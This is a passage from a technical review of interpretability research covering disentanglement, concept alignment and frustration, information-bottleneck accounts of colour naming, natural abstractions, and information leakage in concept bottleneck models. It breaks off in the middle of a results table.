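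To measure how inconsistent the results are, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They applied six methods, including the β-VAE, to seven sets of simple pictures, using six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random starting points for each combination. They scored every model on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, and a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good setting because it had a luckier start.

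A user would therefore need a way to recognise the good runs, but all six measures require the true factors. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, could replace these measures, and found no clear pattern. They also took the settings that had scored best on one dataset and measure and reused them for a new run. On the same data and measure, the new run did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on different data, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure was different too.

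More disentangled representations also did not reliably let a classifier learn the factors from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled. They did not test whether people found more disentangled representations easier to interpret.

### Assumptions that identify factors

Since the pictures alone do not determine the factors, identifying them requires other information. The most direct option is to label the concepts, as concept bottleneck models do. Locatello and colleagues also suggest using data that show which pictures belong together, data ordered in time, and data from an agent that acts on its surroundings and observes the result.

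The four objects show how the choice of paired pictures affects which code a model learns. Suppose the pictures in each training pair differ only in colour or only in shape, and training rewards codes in which few units change within a pair. Changing a red ball into a green one changes one unit of the plain code but both units of the XOR code, so training favours the plain code. Training would favour the XOR code if red balls were instead paired with green bricks, and red bricks with green balls.

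A sparsity penalty can also favour one of two codes that carry the same information. Suppose red and round each apply to 5% of objects, independently. The plain code then has 0.1 active units per object on average and the XOR code has 0.145, so a penalty on activity favours the plain code. This requires the true features to be rare and fairly independent. When one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S", the same kind of penalty has produced absorption in sparse autoencoders.

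Another option is to assume something about how the factors combine. If the data are a weighted sum of independent sources, and the sources do not follow bell curves, independent component analysis can recover them. For example, it can separate two voices recorded by two microphones. Recovery is generally not guaranteed if the sources combine in an arbitrary nonlinear way.

These methods identify the factors that satisfy their assumptions, but those factors may not be the concepts people use. For example, an apple looks ripe because of chemical processes that most people know nothing about. People find the concept "red" useful, though it isn't one of those causes.

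### What it means to match a concept

The apple example comes from *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* by Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), who define when a representation matches a particular person's concepts. They imagine a person with a separate knob for each concept, who turns one knob at a time and watches the representation's units. If she can tell which knob each unit responds to, and how it responds, she can name the unit after that knob's concept.

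In the notation used here, units are aligned with concepts if each unit Zⱼ has the form

Zⱼ = μⱼ(C_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) is the number of the concept that unit j stands for, and Nⱼ is independent noise. Every concept needs at least one unit, and each unit must meet two conditions:

1. While its concept stays fixed, the unit does not change, even if someone changes other properties of the input, named or unnamed.
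2. As its concept increases, the unit's average value either always rises or always falls.

The XOR unit fails the first condition because it depends on both colour and shape. The second condition excludes units that depend on only one concept but scramble its values. A unit that encodes temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius is aligned with temperature, but one that assigns temperatures to numbers in a random order is not, although it carries the same information. Alignment is stricter than disentanglement, which requires only the first condition.

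Alignment also differs from predicting concepts accurately. Suppose a unit for "red" has the value 0.9 for red balls, 0.8 for red bricks, 0.2 for green balls and 0.1 for green bricks. With a cut-off of 0.5 it identifies red objects perfectly, but its exact value also reveals the shape, so it fails the first condition. Conversely, a very noisy unit that depends only on colour could be aligned and still make many mistakes.

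Marconato and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate question, since an aligned explanation could still use concepts that the model never used.

The definition of alignment depends on the person. A unit for "intraepithelial" may be aligned with a doctor's concepts but mean nothing to her patient. The definition also has to be relaxed for practical use, so Marconato and colleagues accept approximate alignment, and only for the concepts that appear in the explanations. They also allow several units to share a group of related concepts, as when two units give an object's position by angle and distance, provided a person can understand how the units work, which only a user study can determine. When concepts influence each other, as the temperature of a piece of metal affects its colour, they know of no suitable measure of alignment.

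### When the person's concepts are incomplete

Even if some units match a person's concepts, the model may rely on another concept that the person lacks. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. She expects that moving closer to one pole means moving farther from the other. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, which she can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

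Parisini and colleagues turn this idea into a test with three directions in a model's activations. Two of them, 1 and 2, stand for known concepts, and the third, 3, comes from a sparse autoencoder. If S₁₂ is the similarity between directions 1 and 2, and so on, the three are frustrated when

sign(S₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁₃ S₂₃)

In the example, depth and the two poles' distances are all negatively correlated with one another. The two distances usually move in opposite directions, even though both fall as depth increases, which would suggest that they rise and fall together. This is mathematically possible and conflicts only with what a person would expect from the two concepts she knows.

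An ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in the activations alike, including those irrelevant to the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier without a concept bottleneck and weighted directions by how much they affected its prediction. The similarity between directions u and v is

S(u,v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv)

F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over examples the classifier was fairly unsure about. Here p is its predicted probability, and g describes how its output score responds to small changes in the activations.

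In 50 simulations, frustration by this measure was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.0054), while the ordinary cosine showed no significant difference (p = 0.118). The researchers then generated 600 datasets, controlling how hidden concepts related to known ones. Concept bottleneck models predicted both the target and the known concepts less accurately when the hidden concepts were frustrating. The unrestricted classifier did about as well with frustrating hidden concepts as with those that fitted the known pattern, so the task itself had not become harder.

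For this type of data, they derived the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(K/U)

K is the part of the variation in the underlying task score that the known concepts can predict, and U is the rest. The best accuracy using only the known concepts is 75% if K and U are equal, and 83% if K is three times U. A frustrating concept can lower K because its effect partly cancels the effects of the known concepts.

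The experiments also included two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment and the missing concept was sentiment intensity. The other was to distinguish gulls from terns in 887 photographs, where the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, also training the model on the missing concept reduced the frustration between the two known concepts.

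The evidence from these tasks is thin. Both results had a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and each came from ten overlapping splits of one dataset. The researchers also chose the missing concepts in advance because they formed a frustrated pattern. These experiments did not test whether the method can help people discover a concept they lack.

### Learning to read unfamiliar units

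A defender of the third premise could reply that people can learn new concepts. Someone using the XOR code, for example, could learn that an object is round when exactly one unit is on. This may work well when there are only a few units or when they follow a simple rule.

Marconato and colleagues estimate, however, that matching a code to ℓ yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the code scrambles the concepts arbitrarily, because each combination may need its own entry in a lookup table. If the code is aligned, the number of examples grows only in proportion to ℓ, because changing each concept once reveals which unit encodes it. A scrambled code's table could have 1,024 entries for ten concepts and about 5 × 10³³ for the 112 bird concepts that Koh and colleagues used, although a real dataset would contain only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

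Most codes are probably much less scrambled than the XOR code. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation can make every unit respond to several features while the features' directions stay at right angles. A linear probe can then find each direction from a moderate number of labelled examples, and a person could read the probes instead of the units. In the XOR code, by contrast, a linear probe for "round" can classify at most three of the four objects correctly.

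Each probe would still need an intervention to check whether the prediction depends on the information the probe decodes. Probes also require labels for every concept, so the match with human concepts comes from the labels, not the bottleneck. Someone who has never thought of depth can't label examples of it, so she can't train a probe to find it.

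## Whether human concepts are themselves efficient compressions

If human concepts were themselves solutions to a bottleneck problem, a machine that solved the same problem might arrive at the same concepts without labels. This is the strongest argument for the third premise, and the best evidence for it comes from colour words. People can see far more colours than they have names for, so each colour word covers a range of shades.

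### Naming colours as a bottleneck

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treat naming as a game between a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees a colour chip, X, and chooses a word, Z. The target, Y, is the colour she has in mind. Her perception is imprecise, so Y follows a bell curve around the chip's true colour:

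p(y|x) ∝ exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²)

The distance between colours is measured in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space based on how dissimilar colours look to people. The spread σ is the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The listener hears the word and averages over the colours the speaker could have meant, giving more weight to colours that people need to talk about more often.

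The best vocabulary maximises I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). The first term is high when the listener pictures nearly the same colour as the speaker, and the second penalises detailed vocabularies. One word for all colours is optimal when β is 1 or more, and each colour chip gets its own word as β approaches zero.

This target differs from a classifier's label because similar colours have overlapping meanings. For example, suppose people talk equally often about crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt. A speaker who sees crimson has crimson in mind 70% of the time and scarlet 30% of the time, and these percentages are reversed for a speaker who sees scarlet. Navy and cobalt overlap in the same way. The last column of the table replaces these meanings with four separate class labels.

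| Vocabulary | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) with overlapping meanings | I(Z;Y) with separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.12 | 2 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One word for crimson and navy, one for scarlet and cobalt | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |

With separate labels, the two ways of pairing the shades are equally good, just as grouping collies with teapots was as good as grouping them with retrievers. If the meanings overlap, pairing the reds is much better, and it is the best code for any β between 0.16 and 1.

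The most efficient vocabulary also depends on how often people need to talk about each color. If they talk about reds nine times as often as blues and can add a third word, splitting the reds adds 0.107 bits of information about the target, compared with only 0.012 bits for splitting the blues.

### How close languages come to the limit

Zaslavsky and colleagues used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and similar data for American English. For each language, they found the β at which its score was closest to the best possible score, then compared the language's colour categories with those of the optimal code at that β.

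They also tested another measure of complexity, the number of common colour words in a language, instead of the information those words carry. The table gives averages for languages they left out when estimating how often people need each colour. The second column ranges from 0, which means the categories are identical, to 1.

| Measure of complexity | Shortfall from the optimum | Difference from the optimal categories |
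|---|---|---|
| Information, I(X;Z) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Number of common words | 0.70 | 0.47 |

So colour vocabularies are close to the limit, and their categories resemble the optimal ones. The model accounts for much of the variation among languages with a single number, β. As β falls, the optimal code splits its categories at certain values of β, and Zaslavsky and colleagues compare these splits to theories of how colour vocabularies grow.

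The same approach works outside colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies it to names for household objects and animals, and finds that a series of optimal codes reproduces parts of the usual hierarchy of animal names. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of research on language and perception, reports that personal pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense also lie near the limit.

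One objection is that nobody measured how often people need to refer to each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred it from the naming data and assumed it was the same for every language. They tested the model on languages they had left out of the fitting, so it was not simply fitted to the languages it was tested on, but the estimate of need still came from how people name colours. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that need alone cannot explain the categories and that the structure of perception matters too.

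The role of perception is a bigger problem for explaining machines. CIELAB and σ describe human vision. A camera that recorded infrared would have different overlaps between colours, and its optimal vocabulary might match no human language. The result therefore shows that human colour words are efficient for beings who see as people do. It also doesn't fix β, which varies between languages, so even a machine with human vision might have a much coarser or finer vocabulary than its user.

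A third question is how languages became efficient, since no one designed them to be. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2024) simulated neural networks that learned a language from earlier learners and used it to communicate. Learning and communication together produced efficient, human-like colour words, but neither did alone. If this is right, a network that only learns to classify images lacks at least one of the pressures that shaped human words.

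### Machines that name colours

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game that required them to communicate. The networks developed codes that balanced accuracy and complexity in much the same way as human languages do. This depended on sending discrete symbols, which acted as a bottleneck. The hidden layers of most networks pass on continuous numbers, so they are under no such pressure to form categories.

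Some of the human-like results in such simulations may also come from their inputs. For example, the agents in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* received colours in CIELAB coordinates, with the frequencies and perceptual noise from Zaslavsky's model.

Language models provide a different test because they learn from text that already contains human colour words. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models to name the 330 chips in English. Text-only models received each colour as red, green and blue values. Many did poorly, often using a simpler system than English speakers do. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better, and Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English. Olmo 2 32B's colour categories looked more like those of some less widely spoken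 languages in the survey.

All the models performed poorly when the researchers used CIELAB coordinates, even though these correspond better to human perception than red, green and blue (RGB) values do. RGB values are common in web pages and code, so the models may have learned which colour names go with which numbers without representing colours as people see them.

To find out whether the models were only repeating English, Imel and Zaslavsky adapted an experiment in which people had passed artificial colour words down a chain of learners:

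1. The researchers assign made-up words to the colours at random.
2. A model sees a small sample of the colours and their words, described only as "features" and "labels".
3. It labels all 330 colours.
4. A sample of its answers becomes the lesson for the next generation.

Errors of memory and generalisation build up along the chain, so the final vocabulary reflects the learner's own tendencies. The researchers tested four large models with vocabularies of 2 to 14 words. All four turned random vocabularies into efficient ones, mostly within about four generations. Gemini's vocabularies covered the same range of complexity as human languages, but the other three models ended up with simple systems.

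Imel and Zaslavsky then rotated each final system around the colour wheel, which keeps the shapes of the categories but moves their boundaries. The rotation made Gemini's systems significantly less efficient, so their efficiency did not come only from having compact categories. The results for the other models were less clear.

This is good evidence that some language models tend to form efficient categories even for made-up words. It is weaker evidence that any learner would, since these models were trained on a great deal of human writing, and Imel and Zaslavsky say the origin of the tendency is unclear. In a small follow-up, Gemini was given circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It again formed regular categories when given the circles as pictures, but had difficulty when given the size and angle as two numbers.

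Agreement is also higher for typical colours than for borderline ones. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that process both images and text were 94–98% accurate on clear examples of the basic colours. On the full set of 330 colour chips, they agreed with computational models of human colour naming 70–83% of the time.

All these tests examine the words a model produces rather than its internal units.

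### Robins, penguins and furniture

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for everyday categories inside language models. They digitised three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well items fit categories such as bird, fruit and furniture. The combined data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

The researchers took the vectors that more than 40 models used for these items. They sorted these into as many groups as there were human categories, using k-means, an algorithm for finding tight clusters. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match.

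All the models did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 for the best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older still and give each word one fixed vector, also did about as well as recent models. Word co-occurrence therefore seems to provide much of the information about everyday categories.

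The models matched people less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether models capture this by measuring how similar each item's vector was to its category's vector. The rank correlation with people's judgements was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that separated categories best tended to match typicality judgements less well. However, a single similarity score could miss typicality stored in another direction.

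Finally, they compared how efficiently the human categories and the models' clusters compressed the items. Their score, where lower is better, was

I(X;Z) + average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group

Here Z is the group an item belongs to. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and support flexible reasoning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also describes the models' compression as harsher than people's.

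This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that human colour words are nearly optimal, because the two studies measured different things. Shani and colleagues had no target Y, so they used a distortion measure, as in rate-distortion theory. They calculated distances in each model's own vector space, and k-means forms its groups by reducing those same distances. The human categories were therefore compared with groups fitted to a space that people never used. They would probably have scored better if the distances had come from people's judgements of similarity, or if the target had been what a listener needs to know.

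The comparison therefore provides little evidence that human concepts are inefficient, but it shows that the groups a model's vectors fall into most easily differ from human categories. The researchers did not test whether the models use those groups. They studied only models whose internal vectors they could obtain, which excluded the leading commercial ones.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

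The evidence on colours and everyday categories covers only a few kinds of concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a more general argument that machines and people will share concepts because they live in the same world. It comes mainly from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, and has three premises:

1. Most of the detail in a system has no effect far away from it. What does matter at a distance fits into a short summary.
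2. Many kinds of learner will find these summaries, because they are what a learner needs for prediction.
3. Most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

If all three are true, a capable machine should learn approximately the concepts that people use. *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion has taken place, calls these concepts natural because "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn them. Wentworth defends the first premise by arguing that science could hardly work if it were false. For example, an engineer can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure without following each molecule.

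Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into mathematics. Take two separate parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of a gas. A summary Z is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

I(X₁;X₂|Z) = 0 (mediation)

H(Z|X₁) = H(Z|X₂) = 0 (redundancy)

Mediation means that once Z is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Z. Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Once it is known, the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other, and a thermometer in either region gives the same reading.

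Wentworth and Lorell proved that if another learner uses a different summary, Z′, that also meets the mediation condition, then Z′ must determine Z. Once Z′ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but each still determines Z. Two independent variables can always give the same value only if that value is constant, so Z must be constant once Z′ is known.

The result survives small errors. If mediation by Z′ fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits, then

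H(Z|Z′) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin with an unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias accounts for everything the two batches have in common. The batches nearly always agree on whether most flips were heads, so someone who has seen one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

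They also proved the converse, that a summary is certain to be translatable from every alternative that meets the mediation condition only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. The other learner could use all of X₁ as its summary, or all of X₂, since either one trivially meets the condition.

This connects the hypothesis to the information bottleneck. If X₁ is the input and X₂ is the target, a representation is sufficient when it meets the mediation condition. The theorem implies that it must then contain the natural latent, if one exists. A minimal sufficient representation therefore contains the natural latent and nothing else about the input. This supports the third premise of the argument about explanation, provided the target is another part of the world and the relevant human concept is a natural latent.

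### Objections to natural abstractions

Natural latents often don't exist. An exact one requires X₁ and X₂ to share some quantity that can be read perfectly from either, and to be independent given that quantity. A person's height and arm span are strongly correlated, but neither determines any shared quantity exactly. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. The theorem doesn't establish how small the errors are for concepts such as "bird" or "arthritis", which is an empirical question.

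The theorem also requires both learners to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide the world into those parts, and use summaries that fully explain the connection between the parts. A person and an image classifier may not make the same predictions, since the classifier can use patterns in the pixels that the person can't see. The classifier also usually predicts a label, which doesn't require a summary that explains how one part of a picture relates to another.

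Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that one summary can be calculated from another. Any invertible scrambling of temperature is still a natural latent, and so is an XOR code for a pair of natural latents. Neither necessarily meets Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment. A person could in principle translate such a code, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that working out which words refer to which latents remains hard.

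Some concepts also depend on people's purposes. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow, so a learner with no interest in gardens could predict how plants behave very well without the concept. The colour model deals with this by including how often people need to refer to each colour. The natural abstraction hypothesis accounts less for purposes, so it fits "temperature" better than "weed".

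*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review from 2023, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. The first could be true without the second. The review supplies formal proofs for several of Wentworth's earlier results, but criticises the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment.

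Wentworth and Lorell point to several observations in favour of the first claim. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the concept. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and different networks often develop similar representations. These are signs of convergence, but most of the networks learned from photographs people took or text people wrote. A stronger test would use a learner whose data people had not selected or described.

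### Letting people choose the level of detail

The bottleneck may still help people even if it doesn't reproduce their concepts. Someone sorting laundry and someone cataloguing a fashion collection need different levels of detail, which a model's designer can provide by varying β. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) tested whether users could pick the right level for a task.

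The researchers trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The encoder represents each picture by one of a limited set of prototypes, which people can view as images. Training rewards the network for predicting the class and for reconstructing the picture, and penalises the entropy of the prototypes. As the researchers raised this penalty, prototypes merged, and at one point a single prototype stood for T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses.

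This group is fairly natural, unlike the arbitrary ones that Kolchinsky and colleagues found on handwritten digits, probably because the network also had to reconstruct the pictures. Merging clothes that look alike would add less error than merging a shirt with a boot. But the group differs from the category "tops" in the researchers' next task, which put dresses with trousers and bags.

In that task, the network had to learn three categories (tops, shoes and other) from one labelled example of each. It did best at an intermediate level of detail, with about 70% accuracy. With too many prototypes, one example didn't generalize to enough of its category, and with too few, the network could no longer distinguish the categories.

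The researchers then recruited 80 people online and divided them into four groups of 20. Each group saw one of two types of model, either as pictures of its prototypes or as a graph of its reconstruction error. Participants chose which of four versions of the model best suited a given way of grouping the clothes.

For the three-category task, 55% of participants who saw the main model's prototypes chose the best version, compared with 10% of those who saw its error graph and 25% expected from guessing. With the other type of model, participants did not do significantly better than chance with either display. Participants also answered two easier questions, for which the most detailed version was correct, and most did well with either display.

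People can therefore use a bottleneck's categories to judge whether it is too coarse for a task, at least with ten types of clothing and one of the two models. The study did not ask them to predict what the model would do with a particular picture or to explain its mistakes.

### Understanding and mental effort

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) asked how much detail people can manage in explanations of reward functions. A reward function defines what an AI agent should aim for by assigning a number to each situation the agent might reach.

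In the first experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward. An information bottleneck with the reward as its target grouped squares with similar rewards, and participants saw the groups as a coloured map with one to eight regions. For comparison, some participants saw maps made using the wrong target, such as horizontal position. These maps could be just as complex but revealed less about the rewards.

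The second experiment was similar, but the rewards depended on how much blue a colour contained. The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 47. The researchers excluded six people from the first and two from the second, mostly for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers.

Participants ranked features by their reward and planned the best route for the agent. They also rated their mental effort on a standard NASA questionnaire. The table shows rank correlations, where "error" means how badly someone could predict the rewards from the map. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

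| Rewards | Ranking and error | Effort and complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | 0.53 |
| Grid, falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | 0.23* |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | 0.24* |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | 0.18* |

On both grids, route planning also got worse as the error rose, with correlations of −0.68 and −0.63, but the relationship was not significant for colours. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to transfer information from a colour chart to a separate route map. When they pooled the results within each experiment and allowed for differences between participants, effort did rise significantly with complexity in both experiments.

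Part of the result was almost inevitable, because people can only rank two squares correctly by luck if the map shows them as the same. The link between complexity and effort is more informative, since it suggests that I(X;Z) roughly tracks how hard an explanation is to use. But that was the weaker of the two links, and a very simple map might be hard to use for other reasons.

In these experiments the researchers wrote the reward function themselves, so they knew the right target and could check every map against it. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying an explanation in this way may make it less faithful.

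## Bottlenecks labelled with human concepts, and what leaks through them

Compression alone does not reliably produce the concepts people use, but designers can build them in. In the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, each unit of Z learns to match a concept that people have labelled in the training examples, so the third premise looks true by design. However, training measures only how well a unit predicts its concept, so the unit can predict it perfectly and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

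### Training and correcting the model

A concept bottleneck model for birds has one unit for black wings, another for a medium-sized body, and so on. The encoder estimates the probability that each concept applies to a photograph, and the predictor works out the species from these estimates. The predictor is often a single linear layer, so a reader can see from its weights how much each concept counts towards each species.

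Engineers can train the two parts in three ways:

1. In independent training, the encoder learns to match the concept labels, and the predictor learns from the labels themselves. The predictor receives the encoder's scores only when the finished model is in use.
2. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from its scores.
3. In joint training, both learn at once, by minimising the error on the target plus λ times the error on the concepts.

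Joint training adjusts the encoder to reduce errors on the target, so it rewards scores that contain useful extra information. Sequential training doesn't reward the encoder for this, but the predictor can still learn to use any extra information in the scores. In independent training, the predictor is trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use extra information in a score such as 0.81.

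A user can also intervene on a named concept by overwriting its score. If the model gives a crow a score of 0.2 for black wings, someone who can see the bird can set the score to 1, and the predictor recalculates the species. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that interventions are useful for more than correcting mistakes. A radiologist who knows that a knee has bone spurs can give the model that information, which would be hard to do by editing pixels.

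Some models use scores without upper or lower limits and convert them to probabilities afterwards. Certainty then corresponds to an infinite score, which can't be entered by hand. As Almudévar and colleagues explain, Koh and colleagues instead set a unit to the 5th percentile of its values for "absent" and the 95th for "present". This works only if the unit's value depends on the concept alone, because otherwise the edit also changes something else.

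### A "striped" score that identifies the species

Suppose the target is which of four equally common animals a picture shows, and a model has learned these scores for the concept "striped":

| Animal | Striped | Hoofed | Score for "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Yes | No | 0.81 |
| Zebra | Yes | Yes | 0.83 |
| Horse | No | Yes | 0.19 |
| Lion | No | No | 0.17 |

Like the unit for "red" whose exact value also revealed the shape, this unit is perfectly accurate after rounding, but its second decimal place identifies the animal. The true concept carries 1 bit about the species and the score carries 2. Task leakage is any case in which a unit carries more information about the target than its concept does:

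I(Zⱼ;Y) > I(Cⱼ;Y)

The same score also reveals whether the animal has hooves. Among these four animals, being striped gives no information about having hooves, so the score carries 1 bit about hooves where the concept carries none. This is leakage between concepts:

I(Zᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

The concept labels do little to prevent this. If every striped animal scored 0.83 and every plain one 0.17, the average concept error would be 0.269 bits. The scores in the table raise that error by less than 0.02 bits and give the predictor one extra bit of information about the species, so joint training would favour them.

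Intervening on a concept score can make the prediction wrong even when the user's input is correct. The predictor has learned to classify a striped animal as a zebra when its stripe score is above 0.82. A user looks at a picture of a tiger, confirms that it is striped and sets the score to 1. The prediction then changes from tiger to zebra.

Rounding every score before it reaches the predictor, as hard concept bottlenecks do, would fix this example. These models can still leak if the encoder's mistakes differ between species. Suppose half the animals of every species are large, so size gives no information about the species. If the encoder calls nearly all zebras large and hardly any lions, the rounded size score helps the predictor tell them apart.

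### Measuring leakage

Two groups reported the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues found, according to Galliamov and colleagues, that joint and sequential training tended to put extra information about the input into the concepts. Maps of the pixels that affected each concept also suggested that, under all three kinds of training, concepts were often not based on meaningful parts of the image. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous concept scores can contain information about the target or other concepts, which a predictor can exploit.

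The definitions above are hard to apply directly because Z is usually continuous and often has many dimensions, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) developed one score for leakage about the task and another for leakage between concepts. Both scores strongly predicted how models behaved under interventions, and did so better than existing measures. This makes them useful in practice, because that behaviour matters to users who want to correct a model.

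Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. The longer representation usually makes the model more accurate and is meant to carry extra information about the task. They found that each concept's representation also carried information about other concepts.

Another way to detect leakage is to test whether concepts that should be useless for predicting the target help to predict it. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, order the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the target, starting with the weakest. They train one simple classifier to predict the target from the true values of the first few concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict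 the target better than the true values do, the scores are leaking. For instance, the score for "young" might help to identify men in celebrity photographs because it also responds to a basketball team's name on a shirt.

This test doesn't depend on how the model's own predictor was trained, but it can miss leakage that a linear classifier can't detect. It also measures available information, while a user may want to know how much of that information the prediction depends on. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) comes closer to this by measuring how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the model's decisions.

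### Requiring a unit to carry only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective. Training a unit to predict its concept raises I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ), so the unit has to carry everything about the concept, but nothing in the objective stops it from carrying other information too. In the extreme, each unit could store the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly. In this sense, the concept layer of an ordinary concept bottleneck model is not a bottleneck, because its labels don't limit what information passes through.

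Their remedy is a penalty on the surplus:

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ)

This is the information about the input that the unit carries beyond the concept. When it is zero, any two pictures with the same concept value give the same distribution of values for the unit, however else they differ. The unit is then a minimal sufficient representation of its concept.

To compute the penalty, they reverse the usual direction and predict the unit from the concept. In their models, a unit should be near 3 if a yes-or-no concept applies and near −3 if it doesn't. The encoder adds noise with a variance of 1, which gives a simple bound in bits:

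I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) ≤ average (μⱼ(x) − g(cⱼ))² / (2 ln 2)

Here μⱼ(x) is the unit's value before the noise, and g(cⱼ) is 3 or −3. If μⱼ(x) typically differs from g(cⱼ) by 0.5, the surplus is at most 0.18 bits. The bound has the same form as the one Sakamoto and Sato derived for neural collapse, with the concept in place of the target. Training minimises the usual errors on the target and the concepts plus γ times the squared distances.

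The penalty also determines how to intervene. To set a concept to "present", a user moves its unit to 3, where training has placed it for every example of that concept. A concept with several values, such as wing colour, can have a target point for each colour. Ordinary concept bottleneck models instead split such a concept into separate yes-or-no questions. In a small test with four classes, Almudévar and colleagues found that a model trained this way was often nearly certain of several classes at once.

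### What the penalty removed

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose properties of the pictures that were not on the list of concepts. They called all of these nuisances, including ones that help to predict the target. They then trained one classifier to guess a nuisance N from the true concepts and another to guess it from the concepts and Z, and calculated

[H(N|C) − H(N|C,Z)] / H(N)

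This is the fraction of uncertainty about the nuisance that Z removes when the concepts are already known. It would be zero if Z carried only the concepts.

Two of the datasets, Shapes3D and MPI3D, consist of pictures of objects with known properties. The task was to name the object's shape. The researchers selected the pictures so that the shape could be determined from the concepts and certain nuisances together, but not from the concepts alone. These nuisances were the floor and wall colours on Shapes3D and the object's horizontal position on MPI3D. Each dataset also had one nuisance irrelevant to the task. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used 64 of 143 attributes as concepts and the rest as nuisances.

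| Measurement | Ordinary model | Concept bottleneck | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant nuisance, Shapes3D | 42.7% | 20.6% | 0% |
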